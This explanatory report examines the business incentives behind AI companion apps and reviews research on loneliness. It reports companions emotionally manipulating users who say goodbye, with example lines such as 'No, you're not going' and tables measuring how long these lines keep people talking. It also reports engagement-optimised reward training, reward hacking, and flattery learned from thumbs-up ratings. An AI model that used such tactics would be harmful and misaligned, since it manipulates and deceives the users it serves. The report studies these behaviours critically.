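Whether longer use pays depends on the sign of the term in brackets. If an hour of chat brings in $0.08 and costs $0.05, the company earns $0.03 on each additional hour. If the hour brings in only $0.03, the company loses $0.02 on it, so a loyal user is worse for the company than one who soon leaves.

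| Payment | Hours a month | Churn | Customer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 subscription | 30 | 20% | $67.50 |
| $15 subscription | 60 | 20% | $60.00 |
| $15 subscription | 60 | 18% | $66.70 |
| Advertising at $0.08 an hour | 30 | 20% | $4.50 |
| Advertising at $0.08 an hour | 60 | 20% | $9.00 |
| Advertising at $0.08 an hour | 60 | 18% | $10.00 |
| Advertising at $0.03 an hour | 30 | 20% | −$3.00 |
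| Advertising at $0.03 an hour | 60 | 20% | −$6.00 |
| Advertising at $0.03 an hour | 60 | 18% | −$6.70 |

When advertising is profitable, doubling a customer's hours of use doubles that customer's value even if they don't stay with the service any longer, whereas doubling a subscriber's hours lowers their value by $7.50 unless churn falls. This is the main reason to expect advertising to create more pressure for long sessions than flat fees do. A subscriber is still worth many times more than a free user, so a company that has both may care most about turning free users into subscribers. It could do that by limiting free chat just when the user most wants to continue.

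MiniMax earned an average of about six cents a month in advertising revenue from each user of Talkie and Xingye in 2025. At the illustrative cost of $0.05 an hour, that covers a little over an hour of chat a month. MiniMax doesn't publish how many hours its users chat or what an hour costs it, so its accounts don't show whether advertising revenue covers the cost of chat.

### From lonely customers to engagement

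More lonely people would mean more potential customers, but that alone doesn't change which design makes the most money. A redesign that lowers each customer's value from $67.50 to $66.70 is a bad investment whether the company has a thousand customers or a million. The number of customers matters when a redesign raises each customer's value but is expensive to develop. A feature that adds $12.50 per customer and costs $1 million to build breaks even at 80,000 customers, and a large lonely population could help a company reach that number.

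For loneliness to strengthen the incentive per customer, lonely people have to respond differently from others. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Lonely users have fewer alternatives, so they stay longer or pay more.
2. Companies can see how much people use a product but not whether it is good for them.
3. Revenue rises with use or with retention.
4. Users who are worse off don't correct the problem by leaving.

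If all four conditions hold, a company that does what raises its revenue will prolong use that does its lonely customers no good, even if nobody at the company intends to.

### Do lonely users have fewer alternatives?

People with few close relationships have fewer alternatives to a chatbot, and companion users in this group turn to AI more often when lonely. If they are also less likely to cancel, the effect on revenue is large. At a margin of $13.50 a month, a customer from a group with 10% monthly churn is worth $135, twice as much as one from a group with 20% churn.

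But people who lack human company still have many chatbots to choose from. A lonely person can switch from Character.AI to Talkie or ChatGPT within minutes, or scroll through videos instead, as most lonely young people in the Gallup study did. Lonely users may also have less money, as the Elon survey suggested, and some may be unable to afford $15 a month however badly they need company. This premise is therefore plausible for how long people use a chatbot and whether they keep using it, but weak for how much they will pay.

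People may stay with one product more because of its memory of them than because they are lonely. Someone who has confided in the same Replika for three years can't take that history to a competitor, and a person with plenty of friends could be just as reluctant to start again as a lonely one. Qian describes Replika users who consider themselves married to their companions and grieve when the companions' personalities seem to change.

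A companion company may also lose money by helping its users. Suppose a redesign encourages subscribers to see friends, and some of them then no longer want the product. If churn rises from 20% to 25%, each customer's value falls by $13.50, from $67.50 to $54. Dating apps have the same problem when their users find partners. The problem disappears if customers who feel better stay out of gratitude or recommend the product, but no company has published figures showing whether they do this more often than they leave.

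### Can companies tell use from welfare?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) provides the economic theory behind the second premise. In its model, a platform user has both impulsive and considered preferences. If the next item appeals to their impulsive preferences, they continue, even if their considered preferences favor stopping. Otherwise, they follow their considered preferences and compare the value of continuing with that of doing something else. The platform observes only how long they stay.

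A simplified version shows why that isn't enough. Suppose a woman means to send 20 messages and then go to bed. After the twentieth, there is a 50% chance that she impulsively sends another, and the same chance after each extra message. On average she sends one extra message, for a total of 21. A redesign then makes replies harder to resist and raises the chance to 90%. She now sends nine extra messages on average, for a total of 29, and would have preferred to send none of those nine.

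Suppose instead that the developer improves the conversation so that she sincerely wants to send 28 messages, and leaves the 50% chance unchanged. Her total is again 29 on average, although the first change made her lose sleep and the second gave her something she valued. In the model, even a company that wants only to make its users happy can choose the wrong design if it judges by engagement.

Companion companies can observe more than this model assumes. A video platform can record that somebody watched for two hours, while a companion app also has the text of the user's conversations. A user who writes "I should have been asleep hours ago" has told the company something about her considered preferences. The company could also ask users a month later how they feel, or why they canceled.

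Companies can measure use faster and more cheaply than loneliness. A company can count messages within hours of changing a model, and every user supplies the data. Loneliness may take weeks to change, many users won't answer a questionnaire, and those who leave are the hardest to reach. Companies could still learn about users' welfare, but most payment models give them no financial reason to do so.

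### Does revenue rise with use?

The third premise, that longer use increases profit, holds for advertising and per-message tokens if an hour of use brings in more than it costs. It holds for flat subscriptions only if longer use causes people to stay subscribed, and it doesn't hold for one-off sales.

MiniMax attributes the growth of its consumer revenue in both 2025 and the first half of 2026 partly to higher user engagement. It also cites a greater willingness to pay and the growth of products such as Hailuo AI, its video generator, but doesn't separate their effects. People who make more videos also count as more engaged, so the statement isn't evidence about companionship in particular.

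Character.AI's heaviest users were the most likely to remain a year later, but they may simply have been more enthusiastic to begin with. Chai has better evidence from experiments. It reported in 2023 that models trained to prolong conversations also kept more users. Companies also need to know how large the effect is, because in the worked example, cutting churn from 20% to 18% still lost money.

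Comparisons between products suggest that people will sometimes pay for short visits. Qian and colleagues estimated that people using romantic and sexual companion websites stayed about five minutes and visited three times a month, or 15 minutes in all. On sites that mix companionship with other uses, people stayed six minutes and visited 16 times, or 96 minutes in all. Many of the sexual sites charge for explicit material, so they can earn money from customers who visit only briefly. The estimates cover websites and miss most app use. Financial comparisons are even more limited, because the researchers could find revenue for only about 4% of the companies specializing in romantic or sexual companions.

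### Do dissatisfied users leave?

If people reliably stopped using products that made them worse off, the problem would correct itself. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, people sometimes do stop. A person's considered side decides whether to open the app, and someone who expects to lose another evening to it may delete it. A design that maximizes the length of each session can therefore reduce total use. A company that tests its designs for a week would miss this loss if most people take a month to quit.

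*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that people correct themselves so well. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, the economists paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which indicates that part of the earlier use was habit.

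Other participants received an app that let them set limits on their own future use. Nobody paid them to use less, but they reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Someone whose use already matched what they wanted on reflection would not have needed limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated from the whole experiment that self-control problems accounted for 31% of the time people spent on these apps. Participants also underestimated those problems somewhat. This makes leaving a less reliable remedy, because people don't fully foresee how much they will use an app they decide to keep.

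None of the participants' apps was a companion app, so the 31% can't be applied to companion apps. A companion could be less habit-forming than a social feed because the user has to write something. It could also be more habit-forming, because leaving can feel like abandoning someone, especially if the chatbot answers a goodbye with a plea to stay. If people see less of their friends as they chat more, they also have fewer alternatives to the chatbot, but this would need evidence.

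By contrast, if MiniMax's user counts mean that more than a quarter of Talkie and Xingye users leave each month, most people evidently have no trouble leaving. But average churn can be high even when a small group stays much longer. Suppose that of 100 new subscribers, 90 are casual users with 30% monthly churn and 10 are attached users with 5%. Average churn in the first month is 27.5%. The casual users supply 90 ÷ 0.30 = 300 months of subscription fees and the attached users supply 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200, so one-tenth of the customers account for two-fifths of the revenue.

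After a year, fewer than seven of the 100 remain, and about five of those come from the attached group. Surveys of current users will therefore find many attached people, even though few of those who tried the product became attached. A company that designs for its long-term subscribers will also be designing mostly for attached people. We can't tell from churn whether they are lonely, dependent or simply fond of the product.

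### Reputation, liability and competition

Companies that exploit their users risk bad publicity, and MiniMax's prospectus lists inappropriate use of its models among the risks to its reputation and business. That risk best deters harms that outsiders can see, such as a sexual message to a child, which someone can screenshot and share. It is a weaker deterrent when a man becomes slightly lonelier over six months, because outsiders have no such evidence and even he and the company may not connect the change with the app.

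Liability has similar limits, but it can be expensive for companies that earn so little per user. At $1.50 per user per year, Character.AI would need a full year's revenue from about 6.7 million users to pay a hypothetical $10 million settlement. Bereaved parents have sued the company, and in late 2025 it stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended chats with its characters, giving up a group of heavy users for the sake of safety and legal protection. Such lawsuits give companies a strong reason to prevent suicides and sexual exploitation, but a much weaker reason to keep adults from wasting time on chatbots, because it is hard to prove in court that an adult would have been happier without one.

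Competition might help if users could recognize a healthier product and switch to it. A companion that ended conversations at bedtime could attract people who were tired of losing sleep. But users compare chatbots after a few conversations, when they can easily notice charm and responsiveness but not the effect on their friendships.

Competition can also drive down prices. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that Meta can offer AI characters cheaply or free because they keep people using Instagram, WhatsApp and its other products, while Character.AI has to cover its computing costs from much smaller revenue. If free characters from large companies make subscriptions hard to sell, smaller companies will have to rely more on selling advertising, which will give them a more direct financial interest in longer conversations. Meta already has this interest because nearly all its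 revenue comes from advertising.

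## What do companion products do to keep people talking?

A company that would earn more from longer conversations still has to get people to talk longer. Critics of companion apps often make three claims without separating them: that a design keeps people talking, that the company chose it for that reason, and that it harms users. An experiment can settle the first. The second requires evidence of what the company's staff knew and wanted, and the third requires evidence about users' lives, which message counts don't provide.

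### When users say goodbye

Researchers know most about what happens when a user tries to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp found that 11% to 20% of users say goodbye to a companion instead of just closing the app, which gives the app a last chance to change their minds. After longer conversations, over half of users say goodbye on some apps, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

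The researchers tested how six apps use that chance. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chatted with the companions in place of a human user. In each chat, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

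| App | Replies that used a manipulative tactic | Carried advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Accounts of the study give the overall share as either 37% or 43%. The latest version gives 37%, which matches its counts, since the five apps other than Flourish used a tactic in 374 of 1,000 replies. The 43% probably comes from an earlier draft. Without Chai, the average of the other four is 43.4%, so that draft may have left Chai out, but this is a guess. Across all 1,200 replies, including Flourish's, the share is 31%.

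Chai carried advertisements, which give a company the most direct reason to prolong conversations, but it used the tactics least of the five apps that used them. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, sold no premium extras and let people leave without using any. Six apps are too few to show whether the way a company earns money affects how its companions say goodbye.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The last two columns of this table come from experiments with human participants.

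| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggesting it is too soon to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Acting hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
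| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Holding the user back | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics at once.

In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that the researchers built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to send a goodbye, and Jessie gave a randomly assigned reply that was either neutral or used one of five tactics. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept them longer than the neutral reply did.

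The most effective tactic was hinting that Jessie had one more thing to say. People sent an average of 3.60 more messages after the hint, compared with 0.23 after the neutral reply. The widely quoted "14 times more" comes from the difference of 3.37 messages, which is over 14 times 0.23. The multiple is large mainly because most people who got the neutral reply left without sending another message. In absolute terms, the hint added three or four short messages and 82 seconds.

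The researchers asked participants how the reply had made them feel. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomized the replies but not the feelings.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants replied politely. After Jessie refused to let them go, one person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

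In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. But participants in both experiments said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and people who have their own reasons to leave may be harder to keep talking.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Acting hurt and holding the user back raised that rating by 24 points or more. Hinting at something more, which had kept people longest, didn't raise it at all. People who imagine quitting an app don't always quit a real one, but a company that tracked both this rating and how long people stayed would drop the first two tactics and keep the hint. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that apps that profit from engagement might consider "only using some of them rather than others".

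### How to train a model on engagement

Nobody has to write a line like "You're leaving already?" for a companion to use it. Training can favor such lines automatically, as an early paper from the company behind Chai makes clear. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a process with three steps:

1. Collect past conversations and label each of the chatbot's replies by what the user did next. In one version, a reply counts as a success if the user sent at least two more messages after it, so in a conversation with ten replies the first eight are successes and the last two are failures.
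2. Train a second, smaller model to predict the label from the conversation so far. This is called a reward model.
3. Each time a user writes, have the chatbot draft four replies, score them with the reward model, and send only the one with the highest score.

The researchers tested this on randomly chosen groups of Chai's users and compared them with users whose chatbot had no reward model. When the reward model was trained on 12 million labeled replies, conversations were 51% longer. In a longer test, they followed new users for 30 days and compared three kinds of label.

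| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have stayed for a month, an increase of 30% means that 13% did.

Training a chatbot to have long conversations lengthened them the most but kept the fewest extra users. Training it to give replies that users didn't reject by asking for another kept twice as many extra users, though it barely lengthened conversations. The second result is much more valuable to a company that charges a flat fee. This kind of training may also be better for users, who presumably ask for another reply because the first was bad.

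Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves. The farewell experiments show how that assumption can fail, since the first kind of label counts even an annoyed "I said I'm leaving" as a success. It also counts a chatbot's reply as a failure if it persuades the user to stop chatting and phone a friend. Users who stop because they are bored, satisfied or asleep all get the same label.

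Yet Chai, which openly trained its models to keep conversations going in 2023, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes among the five apps that used such replies in 2025. Its models had probably changed by then. Even so, training for engagement doesn't necessarily produce companions that pressure users to stay, and the apps that do this may do so for other reasons.

### What Meta has disclosed

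The fullest recent account comes from Meta, whose users can chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. The stated goal is to improve engagement, measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly the average user was active during a test, and depth is how much people used the characters if they used them at all.

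For each version, Meta sampled recent conversations and filtered them for privacy and safety. Human annotators picked the more engaging reply from each pair, and Meta trained a reward model to predict their choices. It trained other models to predict users' behavior, such as whether they would write again within ten minutes. Meta then trained the chat model on high-scoring replies and refined it by reinforcement learning, in which the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Meta thus used its reward model to change the chatbot itself, while Chai used its own only to choose among finished drafts.

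Finally, Meta gave the new model to a random group of users for a week and compared their engagement with that of a group on the old one. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

The eighth, version 12, reduced real users' depth of engagement by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, an unusually high share, but only 43.7% of the time on Meta's internal test conversations. Training had fitted the model to the reward model's scores instead of to what people prefer. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

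Live tests help Meta reject replies that score well but bore users. Replies that hold users' attention but do them no good would raise both breadth and depth, so the tests don't protect users from them. A week is also too short to detect most users who leave later.

Meta trained the model mainly to match annotators' preferences, rather than to maximize the time users spent chatting. Nie and colleagues found most signals from users too noisy to rely on. They used only two, the chance that a user would continue and the chance of a thumbs-up, and only to select training examples. The team also monitored refusals, failures to follow instructions and "preachy" replies. Most people dislike a chatbot that lectures them, but an annotator might also count advice to stop chatting and go to bed as preachy.

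Character.AI has disclosed less. When the venture capital firm a16z invested, it praised the product for a conversational empathy that "captures and holds the consumer's attention". *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) summarizes the company's announcements, which claim that models tuned with community feedback significantly increased engagement. Statsig, which sells software for running experiments, says its customer Character.AI judges success by how entertaining and safe the interactions are. None of this reveals which signals the company rewards or how much weight it gives each.

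### How training on approval produces flattery

Training on users' approval sounds safer than training on time spent, since people approve of replies they like. Meta tried this with its general assistant, using the heart-shaped "Love" reaction users can add to a message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict which replies would get a heart, which was combined with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. Meta gave the new reward a small weight in one version of the assistant and three times that weight in another.

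The heavier weight increased hearts by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, with the biggest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The assistant became bubblier, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one case it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day.

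Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to write messages that ended conversations instead of prolonging them. Meta hadn't intended this. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to measure.

Flattery can arise the same way. Suppose users tell a chatbot that they plan to quit their job and move in with someone they met last week. Suppose also that six in 100 give a thumbs-up to praise for their courage, and four in 100 to a question about money. Training on thumbs-up will then push the model toward praise, even if every engineer involved would have preferred the question.

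In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

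Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, users in a live test seemed to like the model, and the release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

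OpenAI's account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Experiments provide better evidence that people reward flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon reported in October 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to use the model again.

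Companies can reduce flattery if they measure it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on questions designed to provoke them. But some customers wanted the old model back, and the change caused an outcry among people with AI partners. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a study prompted by the outcry, examines how people manage relationships with AI partners.

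### Messages, memory, streaks and paid intimacy

Some companions message users first. Replika often sends its users poems, memes and song recommendations, according to Every's *Artificial Intimacy*. In July 2025 Business Insider published details of Meta's plans for characters that follow up on earlier conversations. A character could follow up only within 14 days and if the user had sent it at least five messages, and it would stop if the user ignored its first attempt. The guidelines for contractors listed user retention as one of the aims. Meta's characters can also send pictures that users didn't ask for. Nie and colleagues say they built this feature to increase engagement.

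An unprompted message from a companion product can be welcome to someone who hears from nobody else all day, but it also competes for attention with messages from friends on the same phone. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, traces such appeals for attention back to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s that beeped when it needed care.

A companion that remembers its user is harder to leave, but Lee and colleagues found that some people rebuild their companion on another company's chatbot by copying over its instructions, often after an update has changed its personality. Memory may also make flattery worse, because a chatbot that knows a user's opinions can agree with them before the user states them. OpenAI said it had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

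A streak is a count of consecutive days of use that returns to zero if the user misses one. Replika similarly gives small rewards for logging in daily. Ani, an anime-style companion that Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, has an affection score. The score rises as the user talks to Ani in ways the character is meant to like, and higher levels unlock more revealing outfits.

Other apps sell intimacy directly. In a WIRED article excerpted by Longreads, a reporter found a companion that would make phone calls, declare its love and send "hot selfies" for about $100 a year. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that such products exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. But the short visits to sexual companion sites suggest that a paywall doesn't always prolong use.

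There is much less experimental evidence on these features than on goodbyes or training, and a 200-day streak may only mean that someone likes the companion.

### Tests of companion-like behavior

Several teams have built tests of how models respond to people who treat them as companions. For INTIMA, a benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts based partly on what people post about their relationships with chatbots. They scored each reply as reinforcing companionship (for example, by flattering the user or claiming humanlike feelings), maintaining a boundary (for example, by mentioning that the chatbot is a program or suggesting a human to talk to), or neither. All four models they tested, from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

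DarkBench, another 2025 test, includes prompts that check whether a chatbot tries to foster a friendship in ways that misrepresent what it is. Meta's Llama 3 70B did so in 97% of replies, the highest rate among 14 models. All of these models are now old, so the results don't describe current ones.

The tests show that general assistants, even with no romantic character to play, will often act like companions if a user invites it. But neither test measures how long users keep talking, and the boundary-keeping scores describe how an assistant behaves, not whether users benefit. A conversation can end after a warm reply, and a lonely person may resent a chatbot that recommends a therapist every time they confide in it.

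Developers can also change a model's behavior without training it. HumaneBench, released in November 2025, tested about 15 models on the same scenarios under different instructions. When told to disregard users' well-being, about two-thirds of the models switched to behavior that was harmful by the benchmark's criteria, such as encouraging someone to keep chatting for hours. The developer of a companion app built on another company's model could therefore produce such behavior by adding a sentence or two of instructions that users would never see.

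### Did companies choose these designs to prolong use?

Researchers at Chai and Meta say their companies set out to increase engagement. Both companies tested different versions of their products and kept the ones that increased it. They considered higher engagement a sign of a better product.

The record on manipulative goodbyes is much less clear. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of how the models learned to talk. Some of the replies may also just be role-play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers chose popular characters, and a brooding mafia boss who says "No, you're not going" may be staying in character. That explanation fits Replika less well, because each user has a single companion that Replika presents as caring. A Replika spokesperson told WIRED in October 2025 that the companion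 lets people log off easily and encourages them to take breaks.

A company that learns about such replies and leaves them in place has made a choice, whatever their origin. Internal test results would show whether the company had compared a version that gives these replies with one that doesn't, and why it chose the one it did. Lawsuits can force companies to produce such documents, but most of what is public so far is accusations. In January 2025, three advocacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Replika's design encourages emotional dependence.

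OpenAI's aims are mixed. It wrote in August 2025 that it doesn't measure ChatGPT's success by time spent, and cares more about whether people do what they came to do. Three months later, The New York Times reported that the head of ChatGPT had set staff a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can want people to return every day without wanting them to stay long. In October 2025, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would allow adult content for verified adults, a feature that would probably have been popular. It abandoned the plan in March 2026, partly because of concerns about emotional attachment, according to Lee and colleagues.

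### Do the designs harm users?

The farewell experiments found only mild immediate harm. Participants lost a minute or so, and some felt angry, guilty or creeped out. The researchers didn't measure sleep, loneliness or friendships. Losing a minute every night, or half an hour for someone who is very attached, could matter much more, but we can't infer that from a single conversation with an unfamiliar companion.

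Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closer to showing harm, because flattery made participants less willing to repair a relationship, which is bad for most people. But this is evidence only about flattery, not about every design that prolongs use. For example, Chai's retention gains from replies that users didn't reject could have come entirely from better conversation.

A Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. According to Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy*, her complaint alleges that the company programmed its chatbots to pose as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, and that as a result the boy no longer wanted to live in the real world. In May 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed because the allegations, if true, could support her claims. Character.AI and Google, its codefendant, agreed to settle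 in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbots' design had contributed to his death.

A trial could test each design separately. For example, researchers could give one group a companion that hints it has one more thing to say whenever the user says goodbye, and another group the same companion without the hints. A month later, they could ask both groups how they had slept, how lonely they felt and how often they had seen their friends.

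## What do randomized trials show about loneliness and well-being?

People usually feel less lonely after fifteen minutes with a friendly chatbot, but trials lasting two to six weeks have found small benefits or none. Both findings can be true, and together they could be good for business, because a product that relieves loneliness each evening without reducing it over time gives people a reason to come back.

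### Relief after one conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with an AI companion, some with a human stranger, and some with the AI while believing it was human. Others watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone rated their current loneliness on a 100-point scale before and afterward. Harvard Business School partly funded the research.

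| Activity | People analyzed | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| AI companion posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell by almost the same amount with the companion as with the stranger, and the claim that a chatbot works as well as a person comes from this result. But groups of about 50 are too small to show that the two work equally well. The paper's test statistics imply a margin of error of nearly 7 points on the difference between them, about as large as the whole effect. Loneliness fell 3.7 points more with the companion than with YouTube, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

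The group that believed Jessie was human had the largest drop, but only 37% of the people who were told this believed it, and the researchers left out the rest. The comparison is therefore no longer randomized, because people who believe such a claim may differ from people who don't.

The study's later journal version also covers journaling. De Freitas (2026) reports in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or YouTube did.

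### Feeling heard

To find out why chatbots relieve loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 adults one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. They instructed the first to be a caring companion, the second to be a formal assistant that sticks to the task, and the third to help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant. Any change with the third chatbot could be due to chance.

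Participants also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for most of the companion's advantage. Feeling heard counted for more than twice as much as ratings of the chatbot's competence, such as whether it kept track of the conversation.

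This explanation is plausible, but participants gave both ratings at the same sitting, and people who feel better may rate the chatbot as more understanding. The assistant also labeled every message as AI-generated, while the companion's screen displayed a message that Jessie was writing.

Asking people about loneliness beforehand might prompt them to report an improvement, so in a further experiment with 713 people, researchers asked only afterward. Loneliness scores averaged 25.6 among companion users and 36.9 among users of the limited chatbot. The relief is therefore probably real, although 15 minutes with a chatbot that will discuss only grammar and sums is a weak comparison.

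### Does the relief last until the next day?

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long study. One group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each session. The other group only rated their loneliness, once a day. The chatbot group had 314 people who completed the seven days, and the comparison group had 362.

Chatbot users' loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points over a session, from 36.6 to 30.7, with the sharpest drop on the first day. After their sessions, they were about 5.5 points less lonely than the comparison group.

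If the benefit lasted from one day to the next, chatbot users should have started their sessions less lonely than people who had no chatbot. Their loneliness ratings before sessions averaged 36.6, while the comparison group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. These ratings show no sign that the benefit lasted overnight. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among the chatbot users. De Freitas himself now describes the effect as "acute rather than durable relief".

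### A chatbot against a fellow student

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that the university's Ruo-Ning Li led with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. The university's account doesn't list a funder.

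Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% both among those who texted the chatbot Sam and among those who kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A student who started at 40 on the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale would end at about 36 with a human partner and about 39 in either of the other groups.

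Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages did, and students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. But students showed Sam less empathy than they showed each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". If so, feeling heard may explain why people feel better after a conversation, but it may not be enough to make them less lonely two weeks later.

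Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. A classmate can suggest lunch or a study group. In the 15-minute experiment, the human stranger was another online worker, whom participants had no reason to expect to meet again. A chatbot could therefore help as much as that stranger and still help much less than a classmate.

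The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the student pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and De Freitas points out that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, so their loneliness had little room to fall.

### Three weeks of Replika

The Princeton trial by Guingrich and Graziano is unusual because it tested a commercial companion app. They asked 183 American adults, with an average age of 34, to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, relationships or social health, which includes whether people feel they belong in their community.

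A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people each can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial scores makes the comparison more precise, but it would still usually miss an effect of 0.1. The result makes a large benefit or harm unlikely, but provides little evidence about small ones.

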